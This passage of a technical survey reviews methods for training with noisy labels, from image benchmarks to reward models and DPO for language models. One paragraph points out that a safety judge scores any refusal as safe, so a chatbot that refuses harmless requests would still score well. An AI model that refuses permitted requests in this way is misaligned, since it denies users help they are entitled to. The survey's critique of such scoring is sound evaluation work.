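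Omitting that step may not have hurt accuracy much. Hendrycks and colleagues added the clean images to the training set of the anchor-point method, and its average error on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 51.9% to 54.0%. Gold Loss Correction, which differs from this version only in its matrix, had an average error of 30.2%. These averages cover noise strengths from 0% to 100% and clean sets of 2,500 to 12,500 images.

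Meta Transition Adaptation also benefits from its initialisation. It starts from the Gold Loss Correction estimate, which first requires a complete training run on the noisy labels, and its score includes that estimate's contribution. Meta Loss Correction, a nearly identical algorithm, does much worse at high noise in the experiments of Kye and colleagues, who did not start it from that estimate.

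Kye and colleagues suspected that many published scores came from tuning on the test set, so they reran the baselines with one network, 1,000 clean images and 5,000 separate validation images. Their table of accuracies (%) includes an important control, oversampling, which fills half of every batch with clean images and trains with the ordinary loss.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric |
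|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | 85.9 | 56.8 | 84.4 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 61.7 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 86.5 | 56.6 | 88.7 | 59.4 | 19.0 | 64.5 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 85.3 | 67.4 | 89.8 | 49.0 | 20.4 | 54.2 |
| Meta Loss Correction | 87.2 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 62.1 | 20.2 | 66.5 |
| Meta Label Correction | 86.6 | 71.9 | 90.3 | 35.2 | 12.9 | 49.2 |
| FasTEN, no label correction | 88.3 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 61.8 | 28.5 | 66.1 |
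| FasTEN | 90.1 | 79.5 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 37.4 | 67.9 |

The ranking of the older methods depends on who runs the experiment. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Shu and colleagues found Meta-Weight-Net 3 points ahead of Gold Loss Correction, but here it was 11 points behind. A lead of a few points in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Oversampling does surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, it reached 83.9% accuracy, as good as the best of the seven baselines that Kye and colleagues reran. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, it beat all seven. But on CIFAR-10 it was 11 points behind Gold Loss Correction and 15 behind Meta Label Correction at 80% symmetric noise, and 5 to 7 points behind the matrix methods at 40% asymmetric noise. A paper that compares its method only with fine-tuning can easily overstate the benefit of meta-learning,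 because oversampling uses the same clean labels more effectively than fine-tuning and takes little more computation than ordinary training.

Kye and colleagues also tested whether the learned weights identify wrong labels. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one. At 80% symmetric noise, the weights from Learning to Reweight had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. When they instead ranked labels by the probability that the classifier trained with those weights gave them, the AUC was 0.87. This agrees with the finding of Ren and colleagues that random weights work almost as well as learned ones under symmetric noise.

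### The size and balance of the clean set

Most experiments use 1,000 clean images, partly because the first papers did. Kye and colleagues varied the number of clean images on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. MSLC, one of their baselines, blends each noisy label with the classifier's predictions, using weights it learns from the clean set.

| Clean images | Meta Label Correction | MSLC | FasTEN |
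|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.9 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| 250 | 42.2 | 63.5 | 79.4 |
| 1,000 | 71.9 | 64.9 | 77.9 |

Meta Label Correction uses the clean images to train a network with about 18,000 parameters, and its accuracy falls by more than half when it has only ten clean images per class. FasTEN's accuracy hardly changes, since it uses the clean images to estimate 90 entries of a label transition matrix and averages the estimation errors over many batches. MSLC does not improve with more clean images, and its blended labels were correct for only 28% of the training set, the same share as the noisy labels.

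The effect of the clean set's size also depends on the type of noise. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, raising the clean set from 2,500 to 12,500 images cut the average error of Gold Loss Correction from 42.4% to 27.3% under uniform noise, but only from 27.1% to 24.7% when each class flipped to one other class. Uniform noise at full strength leaves no information in the noisy labels, so the classifier must learn from the clean images alone. When each class flips to one other class, the labels still contain usable information at full strength, provided that the estimated corruption matrix is right and no two classes flip to the same one.

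A random clean set can also be uneven across classes. With 1,000 random images from 100 equally common classes, the average is ten per class, but we should expect about one class to have three or fewer. The estimate of that class's row of the noise matrix would then depend on very few images. FasTEN avoids this by drawing the same number from every class.

Real collections are often unbalanced as well as mislabelled, but few experiments combine the two problems. In *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, Zhang and Pfister (2021) tested a method that uses no clean set on CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, varying the ratio between the largest and smallest classes. Accuracy fell from 91.8% with equal classes to 85.7% at a ratio of 10 and 65.5% at a ratio of 200. Without noise, at a ratio of 200, Meta-Weight-Net with ten clean images per class was slightly more accurate than their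 method (68.9% against 67.8% on CIFAR-10, and 37.9% against 35.4% on CIFAR-100). A balanced clean set helps here because it indicates how much weight each class should get, which the unbalanced training set cannot do.

### Experiments that leave out the clean labels

If 100 clean images do nearly as well as 1,000, training may not need any. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, trained Meta-Weight-Net with an outer set of 1,000 images whose labels were as noisy as the rest, and replaced the outer loss with the mean absolute error. This loss is 2(1 − u_c), where u_c is the predicted probability of the recorded label c. Its sum over all K possible labels is 2K − 2, whatever the classifier predicts.

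This property makes uniform noise harmless on average. Suppose a share η of the outer labels is redrawn at random from all K classes. The expected outer loss is then

(1 − η) × (clean loss) + (η/K) × (2K − 2)

The second term is constant, so the expected gradient is the clean gradient multiplied by 1 − η. Redrawing 60% of the outer labels therefore makes the expected gradient smaller and its estimates noisier, but does not change its expected direction. The argument does not hold for cross-entropy, because its sum over the labels depends on the prediction. It also does not hold when each class flips to one or two fixed classes, because the wrong labels then shift the gradient consistently in a wrong direction.

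The table gives their accuracies (%). Under two-class flips, the errors of each class are split between two fixed wrong classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | CIFAR-10, 40% two-class flips | CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% two-class flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Weight-Net, clean outer set | 86.5 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 57.4 |
| Noisy outer set, cross-entropy | 84.3 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
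| Noisy outer set, mean absolute error | 86.3 | 85.4 | 63.8 | 57.4 |
| Gold Loss Correction, clean set | 83.5 | 88.9 | 50.8 | 62.2 |

With the robust loss, the noisy outer set matches the clean one under uniform noise, as the theory predicts, and matches it or does slightly worse under two-class flips. But with single-class flips at 30% on CIFAR-10, the noisy set is 2.3 points behind (88.7% against 91.0%). Gold Loss Correction uses the same 1,000 clean labels to beat every version of Meta-Weight-Net under two-class flips. Ghosh and Lan's finding therefore applies to Meta-Weight-Net, whose single weighting curve gains little from clean labels, but doesn't extend to methods that learn which classes annotators confuse.

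Zhang and Pfister replace the clean set with images chosen from the noisy data. After every pass, their method scores each image by how much its loss falls after a trial update, then selects the same number of top-scoring images from each class, about 2,000 in total. An image whose loss falls from 1.5 to 1.1 scores 0.4. An image that the network has already memorised, with a loss of 0.02, can score at most 0.02, and a mislabelled image often scores below zero because the update raises its loss. The trial update involves only the last layer, so the method adds 47% to 87% to the ordinary training time, compared with 319% to 443% for Learning to Reweight.

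With 80% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, this method reached 82.8%, against 73.0% for Learning to Reweight, which used real clean images. But the method also relabelled images with the network's averaged predictions and used MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Without these additions, it only matched Learning to Reweight at 40% noise, a weak baseline because random weights almost matched it too. The share of correct labels in the stand-in set also dropped clearly at 80% noise, and accuracy fell with it.

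The consistency term of *DAC-MR* needs no labels at the outer level. In the paper's experiments, Meta-Weight-Net performed about as well with this term as with clean labels in almost all noise settings. Using the term to learn a noise matrix also worked, giving 62.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 45% of each class flipped to a neighbouring class. The smallest-volume method of Li, Liu and colleagues, which also uses only noisy labels, reached 58.9%.

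The most recent test, in *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026), uses ten collections of small medical images. LiNC gives each training image a trust value between 0 and 1 and trains on a mixture of the recorded label and the network's own prediction, weighted by that value. If p is the predicted probability of the recorded label, the trust value rises when −log p is below the entropy of the prediction and falls when it is above. For example, a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has entropy 0.80, so the trust value rises if the recorded label is the first class (−log 0.7 = 0.36) and falls if it is the second (−log 0.2 = 1.61). After five passes through the training images, LiNC sorts them into noisy, ambiguous and clean groups, and later replaces the labels of the noisy group.

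At 50% symmetric noise, LiNC raised the average accuracy after the last training pass from 58.8% to 80.2%. The gain at the best pass was much smaller, 1.3 points on average over all noise rates. The published averages imply that ordinary training, stopped at its best pass, was about 1 point more accurate than LiNC after its last pass. Moturu and colleagues chose the best pass using the test set, which is not possible in practice, but a small clean validation set could identify a good one. The experiment is therefore a fairly strong argument for having some clean labels, even if they are used only to decide when to stop training.

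The description of the noise also seems to contain an error. Two of the ten collections, of pneumonia X-rays and breast ultrasound images, have only two classes, so flipping half of their labels would remove all information about the true class. Yet ordinary training reached 84.9% and 76.4% accuracy at its best pass, so the actual noise was probably milder than stated. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested LiNC on real labelling errors, and that it may trust a wrong label if the same mistake occurs throughout a collection. With only 10% noise, LiNC lowered the final accuracy on one collection of tissue images from 95.4% to 91.5%.

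In all these tests without clean labels, the correct label is still the most common one in each class, except in the two-class datasets at a nominal 50% noise. Clean labels matter most when the correct label is no longer the most common, because a method trained only on noisy labels can then swap two classes undetected.

### Where the benchmarks stand

On the standard symmetric-noise benchmark, methods that use no clean labels now achieve higher accuracy than those that use 1,000. The table compares accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 80% symmetric noise. The *DAC-MR* entry is Meta-Weight-Net with label correction added. DivideMix uses the size of the loss to guess which labels are wrong, then discards those labels and trains on the images with semi-supervised learning.

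| Method | Year | Clean images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Transition Adaptation | 2020 | 1,000 | 72.4 |
| FasTEN | 2021 | 1,000 | 79.5 |
| Zhang and Pfister's method | 2021 | None | 82.8 |
| DivideMix | 2020 | None | 93.2 |
| *DAC-MR* with label correction | 2023 | None | 94.5 |

The networks, training schedules and noise rules differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points. Most of the gap probably comes from strong image augmentation and from training on the images with suspect labels while ignoring those labels. A method could combine these techniques with a clean set, but the comparison shows that a higher score on this benchmark is no longer good evidence for the value of clean labels.

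Recent papers on clean-set methods mostly compare them with other methods of similar complexity. EBOMLC (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reached 76.0% in the same nominal setting with a small network. Benchmarks have also become more varied. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) keeps the usual 1,000 clean images for CIFAR but also tests a training set that includes images belonging to none of the classes. A noise matrix cannot represent these images because each of its rows corresponds to a true class.

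### Natural errors

Clothing1M is the usual test with natural label errors. It has a million images from online shops, which a program sorted into 14 classes, such as T-shirt, shirt and knitwear, using the surrounding text. It also has about 50,000 training, 14,000 validation and 10,000 test images with checked labels. Shu and colleagues used the 14,000 validation images as their clean set, without the 50,000 checked training images. In one of their examples, a T-shirt is mislabeled "underwear". The network with ordinary training gave "underwear" a probability of 94.2%, while Meta Transition Adaptation recovered the label "T-shirt".

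| Method | Checked images that train or guide the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 68.9 |
| *DAC-MR*, noise matrix | None | 72.8 |
| DivideMix | None | 74.8 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 14,000 | 73.7 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 14,000 | 74.3 |
| Meta Transition Adaptation | 14,000 | 75.6 |
| FasTEN | 47,000 | 77.8 |

Meta Transition Adaptation gains 6.7 points over ordinary training here, compared with 22 and 36 points on CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric and asymmetric noise, respectively. It beats Gold Loss Correction by 1.3 points. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test images alone, so this lead is at best real but small. DivideMix comes within a point of Meta Transition Adaptation without using any clean labels.

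The gains shrink for several reasons. The errors are less severe than in the most extreme artificial settings, so ordinary training already does fairly well. The networks also start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with mostly reliable labels, so they depend less on the noisy labels for their features. Some classes overlap, which limits the accuracy of any classifier. Even a network that Patrini and colleagues trained on the 50,000 clean images alone reached only 75.2%.

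The noise in Clothing1M also doesn't follow the model, because the probability of an error depends on the image and its text. A seller's description is more likely to mislead the program for some garments than for others, so no single matrix is right for every image. The labels didn't come from a known matrix, so researchers can't check the learned one directly, and even comparing the noisy and clean labels on the checked images would give only average error rates. They can therefore judge a learned matrix only by the classifier's accuracy, and Kye and colleagues' tests with the true matrix suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the matrix is correct.

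The methods compared on Clothing1M also use different numbers of clean labels. FasTEN trains directly on more than three times as many clean labels as Meta Transition Adaptation, so its 2.2-point lead may come from the extra labels rather than the method. The feature-based rule of Zhang and colleagues used only 2,000 clean labels, but it trained on a roughly balanced selection of 120,000 noisy images instead of the full million.

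*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) is more careful about this, since it marks which methods train directly on clean images. Its own method uses clean images only to correct labels, then trains on the corrected noisy set. It reached 78.2% with a tenth of the clean data, the best recent result here for a small clean set. Patrini and colleagues reached 80.4% in 2016 by finishing training on the 50,000 clean images, which suggests that this approach is hard to beat when that many checked images are available.

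Results are similar on CIFAR-N, where paid annotators relabelled the CIFAR images. Kye and colleagues tested eight methods with 1,000 clean images each. On the ten-class version, the seven older methods scored between 82.7% and 84.5%, and FasTEN scored 87.0%. On the 100-class version, FasTEN and MSLC tied at 63.5%, and Meta Label Correction scored lowest, at 46.0%. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 83.2% on the 100-class version while ignoring the noise. This is well above all eight methods, so a good pretrained network helped more than any of these ways of using the clean set.

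## Experiments on feedback and fine-tuning data for language models

Chatbots learn partly from judgements of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or other language models judge a set of answers, and a reward model learns from these judgements to score any answer to any prompt. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the reward model has learned from wrong judgements, the chatbot learns to repeat the mistakes.

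*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in real preference data are wrong. The chance of an error also depends on the example. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one of two answers moves it to 2 PM, almost every annotator will pick the right one, but if one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy, annotators will disagree. This is called instance-dependent noise, and a single noise matrix cannot describe it.

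### CleanRM

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small clean set to estimate separate error rates for every answer. An answer x is truly good (1) or bad (0). The rate μ(x) is the probability that a good answer like x gets a bad rating, and ν(x) is the probability that a bad one gets a good rating. The method works as follows:

1. A small network on top of a language model reads the prompt and answer and outputs estimates of μ(x) and ν(x).
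2. A formula turns each noisy rating r into a "recovered" rating, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
3. Optimal transport compares the recovered ratings with the clean ones. It matches noisy examples to clean examples at the lowest total cost, where a match costs more if the ratings differ or the texts are dissimilar. The network's parameters change to reduce this cost.
4. The reward model trains on the noisy ratings with a corrected loss.

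Write ℓ₁ for the reward model's loss if the rating is "good" and ℓ₀ for its loss if the rating is "bad". The corrected losses are

rated good: ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

rated bad: ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose that μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, and the reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of being good. Then ℓ₁ = 0.223 and ℓ₀ = 1.609, and the corrected losses are −0.470 for a good rating and 1.841 for a bad one. If the answer is truly good, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.470) + 0.3 × 1.841 = 0.223 over the possible ratings, which equals ℓ₁, the loss for the correct rating. If it is truly bad, the average is 0.1 × (−0.470) + 0.9 × 1.841 = 1.61, which equals ℓ₀ after rounding.

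This is backward correction with a different matrix for each example. The corrected loss has no lower limit, so a network that memorises individual ratings can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. For example, a good rating has a loss of −2.29 at a predicted probability of 99%. Pan and colleagues use a small output network and early stopping, which should limit this problem.

### What the two theorems assume

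The unbiasedness theorem generalises the calculation above. It assumes that the estimated rates are exact and that μ + ν is below 1 for every answer.

The identifiability theorem is meant to show that the estimates become correct, but it assumes most of that conclusion. It assumes that the distribution of recovered ratings converges to that of the clean ratings for almost every answer, and that the clean examples close to each answer include both good and bad ones.

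The clean examples have no noisy ratings, so the data give only one equation per answer for two unknown rates: how often good answers are rated bad, and how often bad answers are rated good. If 60% of answers like x are good and 46% get good ratings, the rates could be 0.3 and 0.1, or about 0.23 and 0. This ambiguity doesn't affect the reward model, because both pairs of rates convert 46% back to 60%, and the expected corrected loss depends on the rates only through that conversion. It does matter if the rates are used to audit annotators.

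A second, more serious gap is that the proof uses average recovered ratings, but the algorithm has only one rating per answer. With noise rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the recovered rating is 1.5 for an answer rated good and −0.17 for one rated bad. These average to 1 for truly good answers and 0 for truly bad ones, but the algorithm compares 1.5 or −0.17 directly with clean ratings of 1 and 0. If both estimated rates are zero, the recovered ratings are exactly 1 or 0, which lowers the squared error of every possible match. The objective therefore favours zero rates whatever the true rates are. The method also rescales these errors within each batch, which may change this, but the theorem does not cover the rescaling.

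### Results on simulated noise

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public collections of rated answers. HelpSteer has human ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has ratings by GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful an answer is. They converted the ratings to binary labels, which they treated as correct. They kept 5% as the clean set and flipped labels in the rest at rates that depended on the predictions of a reward model trained on the original labels.

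The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average rating. SelectiveRM, the best method without clean data, also uses optimal transport. TrainRef, a 2026 method, uses the clean set.

| Method | Clean set | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
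| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| Meta Loss Correction | Yes | 0.108 | 0.430 | 0.729 |
| FasTEN | Yes | 0.119 | 0.437 | 0.733 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The differences are largest on HelpSteer, probably because its classes are very uneven. The reported errors imply that only about 10% of its test ratings belong to the rarer class. If annotators mislabelled a tenth of the common class, about half of the examples labelled as the rarer class would be mislabelled.

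The four older methods with a clean set do worse than SelectiveRM on all three collections because their models of the noise are too simple, with one matrix (or, in Meta-Weight-Net, one curve) for all examples. They have enough clean labels, since 5% of HelpSteer is well over 1,000 ratings and a two-class matrix has only two unknown rates. An ablation supports this explanation: when Pan and colleagues replaced CleanRM's separate rates with a single flip rate, its R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.100, about the level of the older methods. Clean labels do help methods with a single matrix. Gold Loss Correction scored 0.076, while forward correction with a matrix estimated from noisy labels alone scored −0.100.

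In another ablation, forward correction with the separate rates reached only 0.232 on HelpSteer. By contrast, backward correction did much worse than forward correction in the CIFAR-100 experiment of Patrini and colleagues. The small output network may explain the difference, because it is less able to exploit backward correction's unbounded loss.

The simulation favours CleanRM because a reward model generated the flip rates from the text, and a similar network can probably learn them easily. The errors of tired or careless annotators may be less predictable. The supposedly true labels are also imperfect, since those in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef is modest outside HelpSteer, at 0.010 to 0.017 on PKU-SafeRLHF with four other language models.

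Pan and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two chatbots. They tested the chatbots on HarmBench, FFT and DAN, three sets of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Another language model judged each answer, and the safety score is the share judged safe.

| Reward model | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | LLaMA3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
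| Plain training | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| FasTEN | 0.689 | 0.354 | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

The chatbots rank in the same order as their reward models, so better reward models led to safer answers. But the judge counts any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that also refused harmless requests would score just as well. No chatbot was trained with a reward model that had seen only the original labels, so the scores also do not show how much of the damage from the noise remains.

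### Preference optimisation without a clean set

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of answers. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training. If u is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the other, the loss is −log σ(u). A pair whose preference is reversed therefore acts like a wrong label in a two-class problem.

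The simplest remedy assumes one flip rate η for all pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues derive the loss

−log( (exp(u) + a) / (exp(u) + 1) ), with a = η / (1 − η)

This loss equals forward correction with a symmetric matrix, apart from a constant. If the model strongly disagrees with a recorded preference, with u = −4, the gradient with respect to u has magnitude 0.98 under ordinary DPO and 0.02 under this loss with η = 0.3. They treat a as a setting to tune and prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm. The proof assumes that every pair has one certain right answer, as in the earlier example with separable classes. For pairs on which people really disagree, overestimating the rate would make the model overconfident.

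Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give each pair its own weight. A small network computes the weight from the difference and the sum of the two answers' scores. As in Meta-Weight-Net, a look-ahead step shows how the weights affect an outer loss, but this loss uses no clean labels. The method, PACMR-DPO, builds it in three steps:

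1. Translate the prompt into Chinese and back into English, and leave the two answers unchanged.
2. Take the model's own preference for the original prompt as the label, if the model gives it a probability of at least 60%. Otherwise skip the pair.
3. Compute the loss for predicting this label from the translated prompt.

The method favors weights that make the model's preferences stable when the prompt is reworded. This signal cannot detect a bias toward longer answers, because a model that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent when only the prompt changes.

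The theory behind the method covers a different case. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights recover the clean solution if the outer loss uses the true preference probabilities, but they do not prove that a consistency loss would find these weights. For example, suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% of the labels are flipped at random. Then 58% of the labels favour A, and weighting those labels 1.69 times as heavily as the others restores the ratio of 70 to 30.

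To avoid second derivatives, the method moves the parameters slightly forward and backward along the outer gradient and measures how each pair's training loss changes. This change approximates the inner product that sets the pair's weight. The method also uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

The experiments tested the method on Llama-2-7B with two datasets, dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, with some preferences flipped at random. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won, and many of the rest were ties. Dr.DPO and rDPO are earlier noise-robust versions of DPO. The clean-set version has the same weighting network but computes its outer loss on clean preferences.

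| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Clean-set version | 52.8 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 73.4 | 39.0 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

PACMR-DPO matches the clean-set version in four settings and beats it in the two where 20% of preferences were flipped. The clean set added no measurable benefit in these experiments, as in the image experiments where the outer loss also used no clean labels. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not be representative enough. Random flips at a constant rate are also an easy case, because the recorded preference is still correct more than half the time for every kind of pair.

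The results, including the lead of about 6 points over Dr.DPO, depend heavily on the 60% threshold. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate was 54.6% at a threshold of 55% and 50.9% at 70%.

The learned weights separate right and wrong labels only partly. For summaries with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones, which cut the flipped pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to 10%. For dialogues with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the share hardly changed. PACMR-DPO still won 41% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on these dialogues and lost 17%. Most of that gain must come from something other than detecting wrong labels, as with the gain from Ren and colleagues' random weights.

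### Wrong labels and irrelevant data

When the clean set is an ordinary collection of good examples, the outer level can lower a training example's weight either because the example is wrong or because it is correct but unlike the clean set. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists noisy data and distribution mismatch as separate defects. A weight learned from the clean loss can reflect either one, so a low weight doesn't show that the example is wrong.

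Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, select question-answer pairs for fine-tuning a language model by giving each pair a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Each update needs only first derivatives. It trains the model on a trusted example and a weighted ordinary one, then lowers the ordinary example's weight according to the model's remaining loss on it. Examples that the model cannot fit while also fitting the trusted set therefore lose weight.

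The shortcut assumes that some model could fit all the ordinary pairs perfectly, so there is no need to estimate the lowest achievable loss. Under this and a further assumption, Xiao and colleagues prove that the ideal solution puts all the weight on useful pairs and reaches the lowest possible loss on the trusted set. But a model trained on the trusted set alone would also reach that loss, so the theorem does not show that the large dataset helps.

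In one experiment, the large dataset was Alpaca-cleaned, a cleaned set of instructions, and the trusted dataset was OpenOrca, whose answers contain more complex reasoning. Alpaca-cleaned did not have especially many errors, so the method mostly selected for relevance. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble those of the trusted set.

| Method | Loss on held-out OpenOrca data | Training time (hours) |
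|---|---|---|
| Mixing both sets equally | 0.84 | 10.5 |
| LESS | 0.88 | 28.8 |
| Two-level selection | 0.80 | 11.8 |
| Two-level selection, 10% of answers rewritten | 0.78 | 13.8 |
| Same, with five new answers per question | 0.76 | 30.5 |

Two-level selection took only 12% longer than simple mixing, whereas the early image methods multiplied training time by three to seven. The last two rows add a form of label correction. Weighting can only discard a bad answer along with its question, so the model writes new answers to some questions and trains on those. Rewriting 20% of the answers made training unstable.

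A second experiment is closer to filtering, though the trusted set still defines what counts as a bad example. The large dataset contained 22,000 potentially unsafe instructions and responses, and the trusted set contained only safe ones. The loss on held-out safe data was 0.88 with equal mixing and 0.85 with selection. It fell to 0.82 when the model also rewrote the answers to the questions with the lowest weights.

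*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec et al., 2026) applies the idea to whole conversations. Its method, BOOST, trains a model on a mixture of real conversations and synthetic ones that the same model generated. A small network weights each conversation, and the outer loss is computed on a few real conversations of the kinds that appear in the test, such as negotiations over particular car brands. Like EBOMLC, BOOST estimates the lowest achievable training loss with a second copy of the model's trained parameters.

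The table gives average rewards in the setting with little real data, for the simpler of the two training algorithms. ScaleBiO uses the same outer loss but learns only two weights, one for all the real conversations and one for all the synthetic ones.

| Task | Real data only | Real and synthetic, unweighted | Weights from a strong language model | ScaleBiO | BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (Llama-3-8B) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
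| Car negotiation (GPT-2) | 26.7 | 31.1 | 19.9 | 41.6 | 40.9 |
| Twenty questions (GPT-2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

ScaleBiO gets most of the gain with two weights, so weighting each conversation separately adds comparatively little. Part of the gain probably comes from the outer data itself, because BOOST also trains the model directly on it. Verma and colleagues report no baseline that adds the outer data to the training set.

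Weighting the synthetic conversations by quality scores from a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help. BOOST gave more weight to synthetic conversations that resembled real ones, although the correlation between weight and distance from real conversations was weak for shopping (−0.10) and moderate for negotiation (−0.49). Relevance therefore seems to have mattered more than general quality.

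A bound on the expected number of turns shows the risk of weighting too aggressively, because one of its terms grows as the effective sample size, 1/Σw², shrinks. Spreading the weight equally over 100 conversations instead of 1,000 makes this term about three times larger. The bound holds for weights fixed in advance, but BOOST learns its weights from the data.

### A few human labels and many AI labels

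Language models can label far more comparisons than people can, but their errors are systematic. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that the models prefer longer answers, answers from similar models, and whichever answer comes first. Adding some human labels to a large set of AI labels does not by itself remove these biases.

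Their method, debiased DPO, measures the AI judge's error on the human-labelled pairs and subtracts it:

1. Compute the DPO loss on the many pairs with AI labels.
2. Ask the AI judge to label the human-labelled pairs too.
3. On those pairs, compute the loss with the AI labels minus the loss with the human labels.
4. Subtract this difference from the loss in step 1, and train on the result.

Suppose the AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of the large set. On the human-labelled pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer in 72% of cases and people do so in 51%. The corrected loss then trains the model as if people preferred the longer answer in 70 − (72 − 51) = 49% of cases. The method doesn't need flip rates, a noise matrix or any assumption about how the errors depend on the pair. Unlike CleanRM, it uses both the judge's label and the human label for each human-labelled pair.

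Debiasing adds random error from the small human-labelled set. Suppose people prefer the longer answer half the time, the judge does so 70% of the time, and there are 400 human-labelled pairs. The human labels alone estimate the human preference with a standard error of 0.025. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.020, the same as 625 human labels would give alone. If the judge disagrees on 40% of pairs, the standard error is 0.030, which is worse than ignoring the judge. The corrected estimate is therefore right on average even with a poor judge, but it is more precise than the human labels alone only if the judge is fairly accurate.

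The human-labelled answers may also come from a different model than the large set. The method then weights each human-labelled pair by how much more likely both answers are under the model that wrote the large set than under the model that wrote the pair. These weights can become extreme. If each word of two 200-word answers is 1% more likely under the model that wrote the large set, the pair's weight is 54, and a few such pairs can dominate the correction.

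Xia and colleagues tested the approach on sentiment generation, summarisation and dialogue. It beat simple mixtures of human and AI labels and came close to training on all the available clean labels. Where no human labels existed, they used another model's judgements instead, so those results show that the method can correct one model towards another. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same principle to image generators. It reports the largest gains when the synthetic labels disagreed most with people, and results competitive with fully human-labelled training while using far fewer human labels.

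Whether to add weak labels depends on how many good ones there are. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) describes three regimes for fine-tuning language models on a fixed budget. In one, buying many cheap labels works best, in another, buying a few good ones does, and in between, a mixture gives higher accuracy for the money than either kind alone. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) finds a similar crossover for medical images, where adding labels from a vision-language model does harm once there are more than a certain number of expert labels.

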